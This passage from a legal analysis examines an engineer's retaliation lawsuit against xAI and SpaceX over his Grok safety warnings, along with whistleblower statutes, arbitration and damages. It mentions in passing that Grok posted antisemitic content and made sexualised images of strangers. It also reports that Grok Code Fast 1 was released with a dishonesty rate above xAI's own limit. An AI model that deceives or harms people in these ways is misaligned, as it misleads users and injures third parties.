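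Green's case was different because an aircraft part either passes a required inspection or fails it. His lawyers first cited the entire Federal Aviation Act, and the Court of Appeal researched and identified the relevant regulations itself. A court that did the same for Kim would find no American regulation from 2025 on how to test a chatbot for racial bias or for help with weapons. It would have to rely on general laws against discrimination and weapons, which xAI will say are too far removed from training a language model.

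Several of the cases that Chin reviewed should worry Kim. In one from 1994, an employee of the brewer Anheuser-Busch complained of violations of "Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms laws" without identifying a particular provision, and lost. If Kim's lawyers say little more than "arms and explosives", they will meet the same objection. The court also held that employees can't use this kind of claim to enforce a company's internal policies. That weakens one of the more appealing parts of Kim's story, because Musk's orders to test Grok properly were internal policy, as was xAI's safety framework.

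In another case the court refused to find a fundamental policy against age discrimination by very small employers, because the legislature had deliberately left them out of the statute. xAI could make a similar argument about SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and protected employees who reported problems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so xAI could argue that California considered such duties and rejected them, and that the courts shouldn't impose them through an employment case. The argument would be slightly embarrassing for a company of Musk's, since he had publicly supported the bill. It also doesn't affect Kim's complaints about discrimination, which rest on much older laws.

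### Laws written for AI employees

Kim had difficulty finding a law that xAI was breaking, a common problem among people who work on AI safety, because developers can take very large risks without doing anything illegal. Legislators in California, Brussels and Washington have tried to fill that gap.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
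| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Cover breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |
| Who is protected | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through their work, including contractors | Employees and contractors |
| Subject of the report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act that has happened or is very likely to | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let foreigners steal the technology |
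| Who can receive it | A superior, a colleague with authority to act, the state attorney general or a federal authority | The employer or a public authority, and in some cases the public | A superior, a colleague with authority to act, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress |

#### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after Kim's dismissal, and it took effect three months later. Kim can't use it for either of his claims.

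Kim might not have qualified anyway. SB 53 protects employees with responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, such as deaths caused by a model that its developer can no longer control. Kim ran research tooling and worked for a time on Grok's bias, but no press account mentions any formal responsibility for the risk of such incidents. If only three people at the company work on safety training, as he describes, this narrow definition may cover few others. It may exclude an engineer on another team who notices the shortage.

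The law also defines the dangers narrowly. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It has to come from something like a model giving expert help with a biological or chemical weapon, committing a major crime or cyberattack without real human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The list of weapons doesn't include ordinary bombs. Kim's warning about biological weapons would fit the definition, but his warnings about racial bias and misinformation would not.

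For an employee who does qualify, SB 53 has a major advantage over section 1102.5(b), because it protects a report of danger even if the employee can't identify a broken law. The danger must be specific, though, so a general complaint about weak safeguards might not be protected. Telling a supervisor counts, as it does under the older section. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem, and share reports every quarter with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Such a channel might have allowed a complaint about Ba to bypass him.

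SB 53 may help other employees more through its effect on section 1102.5(b). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that breaks its framework therefore violates a state statute, and section 1102.5(b) protects any employee who reports such a violation, whatever their job. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate well above the limit in its framework. An employee who objected then could have pointed only to a company document. If the release had come in 2026, before xAI dropped the limit in June, the employee would have had a good argument that xAI was breaking California law.

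#### Europe

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. The AI Act extended the directive to cover breaches of the Act itself from 2 August 2026. The European Commission had already opened a confidential channel for reporting such breaches in November 2025.

The directive explicitly covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to occur, which addresses the problem that Kim's warnings were predictions. An employee in Dublin who learned in autumn 2026 that a manager planned to mislead regulators about a model would have fairly clear protection. Kim lost his job almost a year too early for that protection. He also appears to have worked in California for an American company, and each member state enforces the directive through its own employment law, so it probably would not have protected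 him even if he had lost his job later.

#### Washington

One existing federal law comes fairly close to Kim's situation. It prohibits companies with Defense Department contracts from punishing employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, including to a manager responsible for dealing with misconduct. xAI won a contract worth up to $200 million from the department in July 2025. An employee must begin by complaining to the department's inspector general, and none of the press reports mentions such a complaint from Kim.

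Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and House members introduced a companion bill. The bill would suit Kim better than SB 53 does. It doesn't require the employee to work on safety, and it covers warnings about failures to respond to serious dangers as well as violations of federal law, so his weapons warning might qualify even if it described no violation. A warning about racial bias would qualify only if the bias violated federal law or endangered the public.

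The bill had not become law by the end of 2025, and its progress since then is unclear. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

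## How a court decides why someone was fired

Even if at least one of Kim's warnings was protected, he still has to connect it to his dismissal. Managers rarely write down that they are firing someone for complaining, so a jury usually has to infer the reason from dates, documents and what people remember. California law makes this connection easier to prove for whistleblowers than for most other employees who sue.

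### Who has to prove what

Section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code sets the order of proof for retaliation claims under section 1102.5. Kim must first show that his protected warnings were a contributing factor in his dismissal, meaning one of the reasons for it, though not necessarily the main one. He meets this burden if the jury thinks this is more likely than not.

xAI can then try to prove the same-decision defence, which is that it would have dismissed him anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". It has to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard that California judges explain to juries as "highly probable".

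The law doesn't set percentages for the two standards, but invented ones can show how they work together. Suppose the jurors think there is a 60% chance that the warnings contributed to the dismissal and, if they did, a 70% chance that xAI would have dismissed Kim without them. Kim should win, because 60% meets the "more likely than not" standard and 70% is probably too low to count as "highly probable."

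For this defence, xAI must prove that it would have fired Kim anyway; showing that it was entitled to fire him is not enough. An employer that had tolerated someone's faults for a year would have trouble proving that it was about to act on them. Under California's model jury instruction, xAI must also prove that it would have fired Kim at that time, so showing that he would have lost his job later might not help.

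If xAI proves the defence, Kim loses the retaliation claim altogether. The California Court of Appeal has held that an employee who loses this way doesn't count as the winning side in deciding legal fees, according to Borkenheim in *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*.

### The mistinted paint

California courts disagreed for years about whether to follow section 1102.6 or an older test. Justice Kruger's opinion for the state Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022) settled the question.

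Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's home improvement stores in Southern California. He said that in spring 2017 his supervisor, Clarence Moore, began ordering him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had asked for. Lowe's would then have to sell the paint at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained anonymously to PPG's ethics hotline twice and told Moore he wouldn't do it. PPG investigated and eventually told Moore to stop, but kept him as Lawson's supervisor.

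Lawson often missed his sales targets, his scores on visits with managers had fallen sharply, and PPG had put him on a performance improvement plan that spring. Some months later, Moore and Moore's boss recommended firing him, and PPG did.

The trial judge used a test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 US Supreme Court discrimination case. Under that test, the employee first presents enough evidence to suggest retaliation. The employer then gives a lawful reason for the firing, and the employee has to prove that this reason is a pretext. Lawson couldn't show that PPG's complaints about his work were a pretext, so the judge ruled for PPG without a trial.

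Kruger rejected that test for claims under section 1102.5 because, under it, a dismissal has one true reason, lawful or unlawful. The legislature had decided that retaliation need only be one of the reasons. Lawson could therefore admit that he had missed his targets and still win if his complaints had contributed to his dismissal and PPG couldn't prove that it would have fired him anyway.

PPG asked the court to keep the old test at least for deciding which cases go to trial, warning that "meritless claims" would otherwise get through. Kruger refused because employees would then have to show before trial that retaliation was in effect the only reason they were fired, even though at trial they would need to show only that it was one of several reasons.

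She did not decide whether PPG had retaliated. The case went back to the trial court to be reconsidered under the right standard, according to the National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*. Employers can still win without a trial, as Sacramento County did against an analyst in a later case described in SHRM's *Terminated Employee Cannot Bring Whistleblower Retaliation Claim to Trial*. The county had undisputed evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

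The ruling would matter most to Kim if xAI produced a genuine criticism of his work, because he could accept some of it and still argue that his warnings contributed to his firing. But section 1102.6 applies only to his retaliation claim. For wrongful discharge, California courts have generally asked whether the unlawful reason was a *substantial* one, and have often used the *McDonnell Douglas* test before trial. So Kim could win on retaliation and lose on wrongful discharge with the same evidence.

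### The 90-day presumption

Even a contributing factor can be hard to prove when the employer holds most of the evidence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), an analysis of a retaliation bill, quotes the bill's author as saying that just over 90% of retaliation complaints to the state's Labor Commissioner were dismissed. She blamed this largely on workers having to prove their employers' motives.

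The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), in force since January 2024, created a presumption in the employee's favour if the employer retaliates within 90 days of protected activity. As the committee understood an early version, the employee would have to show only that the employer knew about the activity and then acted against them. The court would then presume that the activity was the reason until the employer gave evidence of another one. Kim would still have to prove that his warnings were protected.

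The committee gives the example of an employee caught stealing the day after making a complaint. The presumption would apply, but the employer could easily rebut it by proving the theft. To rebut it in Kim's case, xAI would have to give a lawful reason for firing him and support it with evidence. No such reason from xAI has been reported so far.

It is unclear whether the presumption covers whistleblowers like Kim. The legislature put it in section 98.6, a general ban on retaliation in the Labor Code, and in the equal pay law. The same bill changed only the penalty in section 1102.5. But section 98.6 also covers conduct described in the chapter that contains section 1102.5, so the law firm LCW reads the presumption as covering some whistleblowers. The National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* treats it as covering all three sections.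 However, a California State Senate press release from the bill's author describes a presumption for complaints about wage theft or unequal pay.

The committee's analysis adds to the confusion by stating that section 1102.5 already had a 90-day presumption. Neither that section nor section 1102.6 contains one. Kim's argument from the wording of section 98.6 seems reasonable, but xAI can fairly reply that legislators were already amending section 1102.5 and could have added the presumption there if they had wanted to.

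The wording of section 98.6 is also circular. The presumption applies when an employer takes "any action prohibited by this section", but the section prohibits an action only if it was retaliatory, which is what the employee is trying to prove. California's *Labor Code section 2105*, on work quotas, avoids this by referring to "any adverse action". A court would probably read section 98.6 the same way, since the presumption would otherwise be useless.

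The committee also wavered over how much the employer has to prove. Under the weaker kind of presumption, xAI would only need to produce evidence of a lawful reason, and Kim would then have to prove the link between his warnings and his firing without the presumption's help. Under the stronger kind, xAI would have to persuade the jury that his warnings played no part. California's Evidence Code recognises both kinds and generally gives the stronger effect to presumptions that serve a wider public policy, which would favour Kim. No appeal court appears to have settled any of these questions.

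### Counting back from September

If xAI dismissed Kim on 15 September 2025, the 90-day period began on 17 June. Grok's antisemitic posts appeared on 8 July, 69 days before the dismissal, so anything Kim reported from his work on Grok's bias after those posts falls within the period. The August dispute over Grok Code 1 does too, but it helps him with the presumption only if he made a protected disclosure about it.

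The presumption doesn't cover Kim's warnings from 2024 and early 2025. He can still rely on them, but he would have to prove their connection to his firing, and a gap of a year or more would make that difficult unless he kept repeating them.

The press accounts leave out most of the dates a court would want.

| Missing date | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Each report of racial bias | Reports after mid-June fall within the 90 days |
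| Each warning about weapons | A warning in September 2025 would be much stronger evidence than one in 2024 |
| Any objection Kim made over Grok Code 1 | Without one, the dispute shows Ba's attitude but gives him nothing to retaliate for |
| When Ba learned of the presentation | He couldn't have acted to stop a talk he didn't know about |
| When Ba decided that Kim should go | A warning given after the decision can't have caused it |
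| Kim's last day of employment | If a court counted from 30 September, the period would begin on 2 July |

The date of Ba's decision probably matters most. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a federal retaliation case, the US Supreme Court held that going ahead with something an employer was already planning is not evidence of retaliation. A message from Ba in early June about replacing Kim would badly weaken any theory based on the bias work, the August dispute or the presentation, but not one based on warnings Kim had given before June.

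Opponents of SB 497, including the California Chamber of Commerce, pointed out that courts already consider timing, and that a pay rise or promotion between the complaint and the dismissal can weaken the inference of retaliation. xAI promoted Kim within months of hiring him. If he had already begun complaining by then, the company can argue that it didn't hold his complaints against him. It can make a similar argument if a manager who knew of his earlier warnings chose him to re-examine Grok's bias in July. Kim's best answer would be that something changed over the summer, perhaps because he now had findings and was about to present them to people above Ba.

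### Ba's motive

Kim's lawyers say in the complaint, quoted by Bellan, that Ba wanted to "silence his repeated complaints about AI safety and biases". Their best evidence is that Kim was fired just before he was due to speak to the leadership. If Ba knew roughly what Kim was going to present, a jury could reasonably find from that and the timing alone that the warnings contributed to the firing.

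The case would be less clear if Ba had already decided to dismiss Kim for a lawful reason and brought the date forward to avoid the presentation. The warnings would then have affected when Kim left but perhaps not whether he did. Kruger quoted a federal definition of a contributing factor as anything that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision". Kim would argue that the outcome includes the date, while xAI would argue that it was the dismissal itself.

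Ba's alleged failure to give a satisfactory reason proves little by itself. An at-will employer doesn't have to give a reason, and managers often avoid it because they dislike the conversation or fear a lawsuit. If Ba gave a reason that Kim found unconvincing, xAI will find it awkward to offer a different one in court, because juries tend to distrust employers whose explanations change. If he gave none, xAI can still offer one now, but it will need documents from 2025 to show that it didn't come up with the reason later.

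Ba's alleged remarks about safety are weaker evidence of motive than they sound, because a supervisor can think safety work is pointless and still dismiss someone for an unrelated reason. The remarks would count for more if Ba made them in September, in reply to the findings Kim planned to present, than if he made them in casual conversation in 2024.

#### The farewell post

Of the documents the press has reported, Kim's own farewell post of 3 October 2025 helps xAI most. In the lines Bellan quotes, he praised his group's work and began a story about standing at a whiteboard with xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin on his first day.

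xAI could use the post in two ways. It could argue that Kim left by agreement, in which case there was no dismissal to explain. Or it could accept that it dismissed him and argue that he didn't connect this with safety until later. A man who believed that his employer had fired him for warning about biological weapons might have been expected to sound angrier two or three weeks afterwards.

Neither argument is very strong. People write farewell posts for future employers and former colleagues, and very few use them to accuse a former boss of breaking the law. Kim's pride in speed is slightly awkward given that he says he thought xAI was moving too fast, but building fast research tools was his job. The lines Bellan quotes contain no thanks to Ba, though Kim may have thanked him later in the post.

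Kim's post doesn't support his lawsuit, but it would hurt him much more if he had said in it that he chose to leave, because that would contradict the lawsuit.

### Does Musk's support for testing help Kim?

Fear that the presentation would expose Ba for ignoring Musk's orders is probably a more convincing motive for him than irritation with a colleague who kept bringing up safety.

The companies can reply that xAI had no reason to punish an employee for wanting what its chief executive wanted. But a company acts through its managers, and if Ba made the decision, a court will ordinarily treat his motive as xAI's. PPG's senior management had also sided with Lawson about the paint and ordered Moore to stop, and that did not defeat Lawson's claim. xAI would have a stronger defense if someone independent of Ba had reviewed the dismissal and approved it for other reasons. Press accounts of the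 lawsuit mention no such review.

Kim's claim would fail if Ba dismissed him only to hide that Ba was ignoring Musk's orders. Disobeying Musk isn't illegal, so Ba would have been retaliating against a report that company policy had been broken, which section 1102.5 doesn't protect. Kim would need to show that Ba was also worried about a report of law-breaking. The same slides could have reported both the policy breach and law-breaking. Since Ba may have been worried about both, the contributing-factor standard would help Kim.

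Musk's support also makes the same-decision defence more awkward to present. The obvious witness on why Kim was fired is Ba, who has left xAI and whom Kim accuses of defying Musk, its chief executive. xAI would be asking the jury to trust Ba's judgment about Kim while perhaps not wanting to defend his judgment about safety.

### Records that could settle it

Before trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a stage that American lawyers call discovery. The dates on Ba's messages about Kim, the calendar invitation and any draft termination letter might show when Ba decided that Kim should go. Other useful records on the reason for the dismissal would be:

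- Kim's performance reviews, bonuses and share awards, especially any from before his first warning
- records of who took over his work, and of how xAI treated other people at his level who did or didn't complain about safety
- his exit paperwork and final payslip

Kim's exit paperwork and payroll records from September 2025, months before the lawsuit, could show whether xAI thought it was firing him. California employers must give written notice to someone they discharge or lay off, but not to someone who resigns. They must also pay a discharged employee's final wages immediately, while an employee who resigns without notice may have to wait up to 72 hours.

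xAI can ask for Kim's records too, including drafts of the farewell post, job applications and messages to friends about why he was leaving. If he told someone that week that Ba had got rid of him over the presentation, xAI could no longer plausibly argue that he thought of the connection later.

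## Who is being sued, where the case is heard and what Kim could win

xAI and SpaceX have probably responded to Kim's lawsuit in court by now, but nobody seems to have reported what they said. In California a plaintiff normally has 60 days to deliver the complaint to the defendants, who then have 30 days to respond. Kim sued on 9 June 2026, so the ordinary deadline fell in early September, though the two sides can agree to extend it and judges often allow more time. As of early December the press had reported no hearing date, transfer, ruling or settlement.

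Before answering the allegations, the companies could file a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss a claim because it would fail even if every allegation were true. In its demurrer, xAI would presumably argue that Kim never identified a law it was breaking. The companies could also try to move the case from the Santa Clara court to federal court or to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge and jury.

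Getting the case into federal court looks difficult. SpaceX did so in a case brought by eight of its former employees because the two sides were citizens of different states, according to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit* (2026), a collection of case summaries. A company counts as a citizen of the state where it has its headquarters, and xAI's was in Palo Alto, California. If it was still there in June 2026, and Kim lives in California, his case can't get into federal court on the same grounds.

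### Why SpaceX is a harder target than xAI

Kim blames Ba for almost everything that happened to him, but he probably couldn't sue Ba for it. Most courts have read section 1102.5 as making employers liable, not individual managers, and an employee can bring a wrongful discharge claim only against the employer. xAI was Kim's employer, so it would be liable if Ba fired him for an illegal reason.

SpaceX can argue that it never employed Kim and, until February 2026, didn't own the company that did. American law treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate, so buying xAI did not in itself make SpaceX responsible for xAI's debts. The US Supreme Court restated that rule in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case. The Court also said that a parent is liable for its own acts, and for its subsidiary's if the separation between them is a sham.

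Whether SpaceX is responsible for xAI's liabilities depends largely on how it bought the company. If xAI merged into SpaceX and ceased to exist, SpaceX inherited all its liabilities, including lawsuits. If SpaceX bought xAI's shares, or merged xAI with a shell company created for the deal, xAI survived and kept its own liabilities. If SpaceX bought only xAI's assets, it would generally be responsible only for the liabilities it agreed to take on, although courts make an exception when the buyer is merely the old company under a new name.

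Reports describe xAI as a SpaceX subsidiary, and Kim has named it as a separate defendant, which suggests that it is still a separate legal entity. Its new trading name, SpaceXAI, doesn't change its legal liabilities. SpaceX may still have agreed in the purchase contract to cover claims like Kim's, but press accounts of the lawsuit don't describe the contract.

Kim could also argue that the court should treat the two companies as one. California courts will do this if the companies' affairs are so mixed that they have no independent existence, and if treating them as separate would be unjust. Typical evidence is a shared bank account, or a subsidiary left without enough money to pay its debts. Musk controlled both companies in September 2025, which helps Kim's argument but isn't enough by itself. Kim would also find it hard to show injustice while xAI can pay a judgment.

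In employment cases, courts sometimes treat two companies as a single employer, and they give most weight to who controlled hiring and firing. Kim says that was Ba, at xAI. SpaceX therefore seems to have a good chance of getting out of the case, unless the purchase contract or a later merger made it responsible.

SpaceX's securities filings may not reveal much about the case. A listed company has to describe its important lawsuits to investors, but the rules generally exempt a claim for damages worth less than 10% of the company's current assets. As long as SpaceX holds most of the $75 billion from its share offering in cash, it could leave out a claim worth several billion dollars. Investors could therefore infer almost nothing about how SpaceX rates Kim's chances if it doesn't mention his lawsuit.

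### Could arbitration take the case from a jury?

If Kim signed an arbitration agreement when he joined xAI, he will probably lose his right to a jury. Federal law requires courts to enforce such agreements in most employment contracts. A 2019 California law made it a crime to require employees to sign them, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked it because it conflicted with federal law (ABA Journal, *9th Circuit blocks California's ban on forced arbitration agreements in workplace disputes*). So xAI could legally make arbitration a condition of the job.

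No press account of Kim's case mentions an arbitration agreement. Some evidence suggests that xAI had one with at least one other employee. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025), answering a lawsuit from xAI, told a federal court that a former senior finance employee of xAI had recently filed an arbitration demand. He said he had left because he wouldn't tolerate unlawful activity he saw there. OpenAI had an interest in repeating his allegation, but little reason to invent the arbitration. Kim, an engineer hired in 2024, may well have received the same paperwork, though this isn't confirmed.

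In principle Kim would have the same rights before an arbitrator. The California Supreme Court decided in 2000 that an employer's arbitration agreement must allow every remedy available in court, provide for adequate exchange of documents and make the employer pay the extra costs of arbitration. But a hearing would usually be private, so the slides for Kim's September presentation might never become public. He would also have very little chance of getting a bad decision overturned. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a Black former Tesla employee's challenge to an arbitration that Tesla had won, because he had not met the "high bar" for overturning the decision, according to Berg (2026), in *9th Circ. Backs Tesla In Challenge To Race Bias Arbitration*.

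Kim might escape an arbitration agreement on other grounds. xAI would have to prove that he accepted it, and employers sometimes can't. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the medical supplier Thermo Fisher couldn't bind a worker with emails that might have gone unread (Law360, *Unread Arbitration Emails Are Unenforceable, 9th Circ. Rules*). An employer can also lose the right to arbitrate by acting as though it accepts having the case in court, so xAI may have waited too long if it has spent the autumn exchanging documents with Kim's lawyers in Santa Clara.

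### Eight SpaceX employees and an open letter

SpaceX has fought hard for arbitration in employment disputes. The best-known of these disputes also involves employees who lost their jobs after criticising the company internally.

In 2022, after news reports of sexual harassment allegations at SpaceX, a group of employees wrote an open letter to management about Musk's posts on Twitter. They said the posts, some of them sexually explicit, amounted to sexual harassment. They called Musk a "distraction and embarrassment" and asked executives to disavow his comments, according to Brittain (2026) in *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*, for Reuters. One post mocked an allegation, which Musk denies, that he had touched and propositioned a flight attendant.

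SpaceX fired four of the employees who wrote the open letter the day after it circulated. The company cited their part in "conceiving, writing, and distributing the Open Letter", according to *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration* (Santiago, 2026). Over the next few weeks, its personnel department questioned others it suspected of helping. Four more admitted helping and were also fired. SpaceX fired a ninth employee over the letter, but that person isn't part of the lawsuit.

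That makes their case easier than Kim's in one respect, since Kim has to persuade a jury to infer a connection that SpaceX largely stated to these employees. According to *SpaceX Loses Appeal to Force Sexual Harassment Lawsuit Into Private Arbitration* (McKay, 2026), the company told many of them that the letter had played a part in the decision, and a senior official complained to several that the letter had wasted a great deal of the company's time.

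The eight first complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which dismissed the complaints for lack of jurisdiction. In June 2024 they sued SpaceX and Musk in a California court. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2024), alleged that Musk personally ordered the firings. The claims included a hostile work environment, discrimination, wrongful termination and whistleblower retaliation. SpaceX denies the allegations. It filed an answer, moved the case to federal court and then asked the judge to send it to arbitration because all eight had signed agreements to arbitrate.

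#### The ruling of 10 November 2026

The employees relied on the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act, a federal law that took effect in March 2022. It lets a person who alleges sexual harassment refuse arbitration even if they agreed to it in advance. SpaceX argued that the employees must first describe conduct serious enough to survive a motion to dismiss, the usual early test of whether a lawsuit states a valid claim. A district judge ruled against SpaceX in 2025, and the company appealed.

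The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one. Judge Michelle Friedland wrote that "allege" just means to assert that something is true, and that Congress could have used the stricter standard in this law, as it had in others. She also held that being fired for opposing alleged harassment is part of a harassment dispute, so the whole case, including the retaliation claims, stays in court. Judge Danielle Forrest agreed with her.

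Judge Eric Tung dissented. He would have asked whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to harassment under the law, because otherwise anyone who "so much as purports to allege" it could avoid arbitration. His concern has some merit, since a plaintiff could add a weak harassment claim to an ordinary pay dispute. But his test would make judges decide part of the case before deciding whether a court or an arbitrator should hear it.

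The ruling decides only where the case will be heard. More than four years after the firings, no court has decided whether SpaceX harassed or retaliated against anyone. In mid-November it was unclear whether SpaceX would ask the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider.

SpaceX has tried to move other employees' lawsuits to arbitration. In November 2025 a California appeals court refused to send to arbitration a former employee's claim that her boss had forced her into a sexual relationship in exchange for career advancement (Elletson, 2025, *Appeals Court Won't Kick SpaceX Sex Bias Suit To Arbitration*). *Shumway v. SpaceX, et al* (2026), a National Women's Law Center note on its brief supporting another plaintiff, describes a further appeal that had reached the Ninth Circuit by June. SpaceX's record suggests that xAI, which it now owns, will try to enforce any arbitration agreement Kim signed.

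#### Why the exception seems not to help Kim

Employment Practices Solutions' *Ninth Circuit Evaluates EFAA Pleading Requirements* (2026), a consultancy's summary for employers, gives the ruling's test. The plaintiff must allege sexually harassing conduct, and the case must relate to that dispute. Friedland made it easier to get a weak allegation past the judge, but the plaintiff must still make one. None of the reports of Kim's lawsuit mentions an allegation of sexual harassment.

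The sexualised images that Grok made of strangers don't fill the gap, because Kim isn't reported to say that anyone at xAI harassed him.

The eight SpaceX employees can take a whistleblower claim to a jury because they also allege harassment. Kim's whistleblower claim, which concerns racial bias and biological weapons, would go to a private arbitrator if he signed an arbitration agreement, however important the warning was. Anthony Lewis, a Tesla worker, relied on the harassment exception when he tried to avoid arbitration of a lawsuit that included a section 1102.5 claim, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He accepted that his agreement covered the dispute.

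Even a harassment dispute can fall outside the exception if it began before the law took effect. The Ninth Circuit sent a former Netflix employee to arbitration for that reason in July 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Netflix Harassment Suit Belongs In Arbitration*.

### What Kim could win

Kim is seeking unspecified damages, according to Claims Journal. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* reports that his demands include compensation for equity he forfeited, punitive damages and a declaration that the companies acted unlawfully.

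The ordinary part of Kim's claim is for lost pay. A dismissed employee has to make reasonable efforts to find similar work, and the court deducts what he earns, so Kim's salary from the Center for AI Safety will reduce this part of the claim from June 2026. He can also ask for compensation for distress, though xAI would probably show the jury his cheerful farewell post to dispute this.

His equity is likely to be worth much more. AI companies pay engineers partly in shares or share options that they earn gradually, often over four years, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. A non-profit has no shares to replace them. To recover the lost equity, Kim must show with reasonable certainty that he would have stayed long enough to earn it. xAI can reply that it could have lawfully dismissed him at any time, and that half of its founders had left by February 2026. If he had already earned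 some of the shares and xAI kept them, he has a simpler claim to those.

#### A hypothetical: 24,000 lost shares

Suppose Kim lost shares that became 24,000 SpaceX shares after the purchase, and that he would have earned 1,000 of them a month for two years from October 2025. Suppose also that each was worth $50 when he left. These numbers are invented, and the reports don't give his real ones. The other two prices in the table are SpaceX's actual offer price in June 2026 and its closing price on its first day of trading.

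The calculation is

lost equity = shares he would have earned × price per share.

| Price the court uses | Kim would have stayed one more year | Kim would have stayed two more years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50, at dismissal (invented) | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| $135, offer price | $1,620,000 | $3,240,000 |
| $160.95, first-day close | $1,931,400 | $3,862,800 |

The largest figure is more than six times the smallest, although all of them assume the same conduct by Ba. Kim will want the court to use a price from after the share offering. xAI will want the price on the day he left, arguing that nobody could be sure that day of the purchase or the offering. Courts have used different dates to value lost shares, depending partly on when the employee would have been free to sell. If Kim had options, the court would also subtract what he would have paid for the shares, making the result even more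 sensitive to the share price. A fall in SpaceX's shares before the trial could weaken Kim's argument for a later date.

#### Punitive damages

Punitive damages punish the defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff. To win them, Kim would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so proving that xAI fired him illegally might not be enough. Punitive damages are available for wrongful discharge, but it is less certain that they are available for retaliation, which is the easier of the two claims for him to prove.

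California also allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or "managing agent" committed the wrong, authorised it or later approved it. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), a manager who ran eight convenience stores had fired a worker for giving evidence at a colleague's unemployment hearing. The California Supreme Court decided that she was a managing agent because she had real discretion over how the company operated the stores. Ba was a co-founder who reportedly ran both research and safety, so he should qualify easily, and Kim wouldn't then have to show that Musk approved Ba's conduct.

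No SpaceX manager, except possibly Musk, is reported to have had any part in the dismissal, and Kim's lawyers describe Musk as a supporter of safety testing. The lawyers still have a reason to want SpaceX in the case, because a jury setting punitive damages considers how much the defendant can afford. The US Supreme Court has said that, under the Constitution, few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will survive, and that when the compensation is already large, an equal amount may be the limit.

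#### Legal fees

The judge can order xAI to pay Kim's lawyers' reasonable fees if he wins on retaliation, but not if he wins only on wrongful discharge. In a case that lasts years, these fees can be as large as the lost salary, which gives xAI a reason to settle if the evidence starts to favor Kim. The retaliation law also allows a penalty of up to $10,000, paid to the employee, but the shares could be worth far more.

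#### The Unfair Competition Law

Kim's lawyers accuse xAI of unfair business practices, but it isn't clear whether this is a separate claim. Claims Journal mentions only retaliation and wrongful discharge. The lawyers may cite California's Unfair Competition Law only as one of the laws that Kim thought xAI was breaking.

A separate claim over unfair practices would bring Kim little money. The law lets a private plaintiff recover money or property that the defendant took from him and seek an order to stop the practice, but it doesn't allow compensatory or punitive damages. Pay that Kim had earned but not received would count as his property, and shares he had already earned might too, but shares he only hoped to earn would not. He would also have to show that the unfair practice itself caused him to lose money or property. Losing his job for complaining that xAI misled its customers may not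 meet that requirement.

In theory, a court order to stop an unfair practice could affect Grok. For example, a judge might forbid xAI from advertising safety testing that it doesn't do. But Kim would need evidence that the practice continues, and he has had no inside access to the company since September 2025.

#### A declaration

A court declaration states the parties' legal rights. Judges mostly use declarations to settle what people must do in future, for example by deciding whether a contract still binds them, and often refuse to issue one that would only repeat a verdict about the past. Kim no longer works at xAI, so a declaration would change nothing between them. He may want one because it would be a judge's public finding that his dismissal was illegal. Most employment lawsuits end in a settlement, which would probably give him money without such a finding.

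## What happened to AI staff elsewhere who raised safety concerns

Few AI employees who fall out with their company over safety sue it. More often they resign and publish their reasons, or lose their jobs and dispute the cause in the press. An unknown number say nothing, sometimes because their contract gives them a financial reason to keep quiet. The case most similar to Kim's involves a robotics company.

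### Gruendel and the refrigerator door

Figure AI, a California start-up that builds humanoid robots, fired its head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, in September 2025, the same month Kim lost his job. Gruendel sued on 21 November in the federal court for Northern California. He accuses Figure of dismissing his concerns and his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted a robot on the market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Kim makes much the same accusation against Ba.

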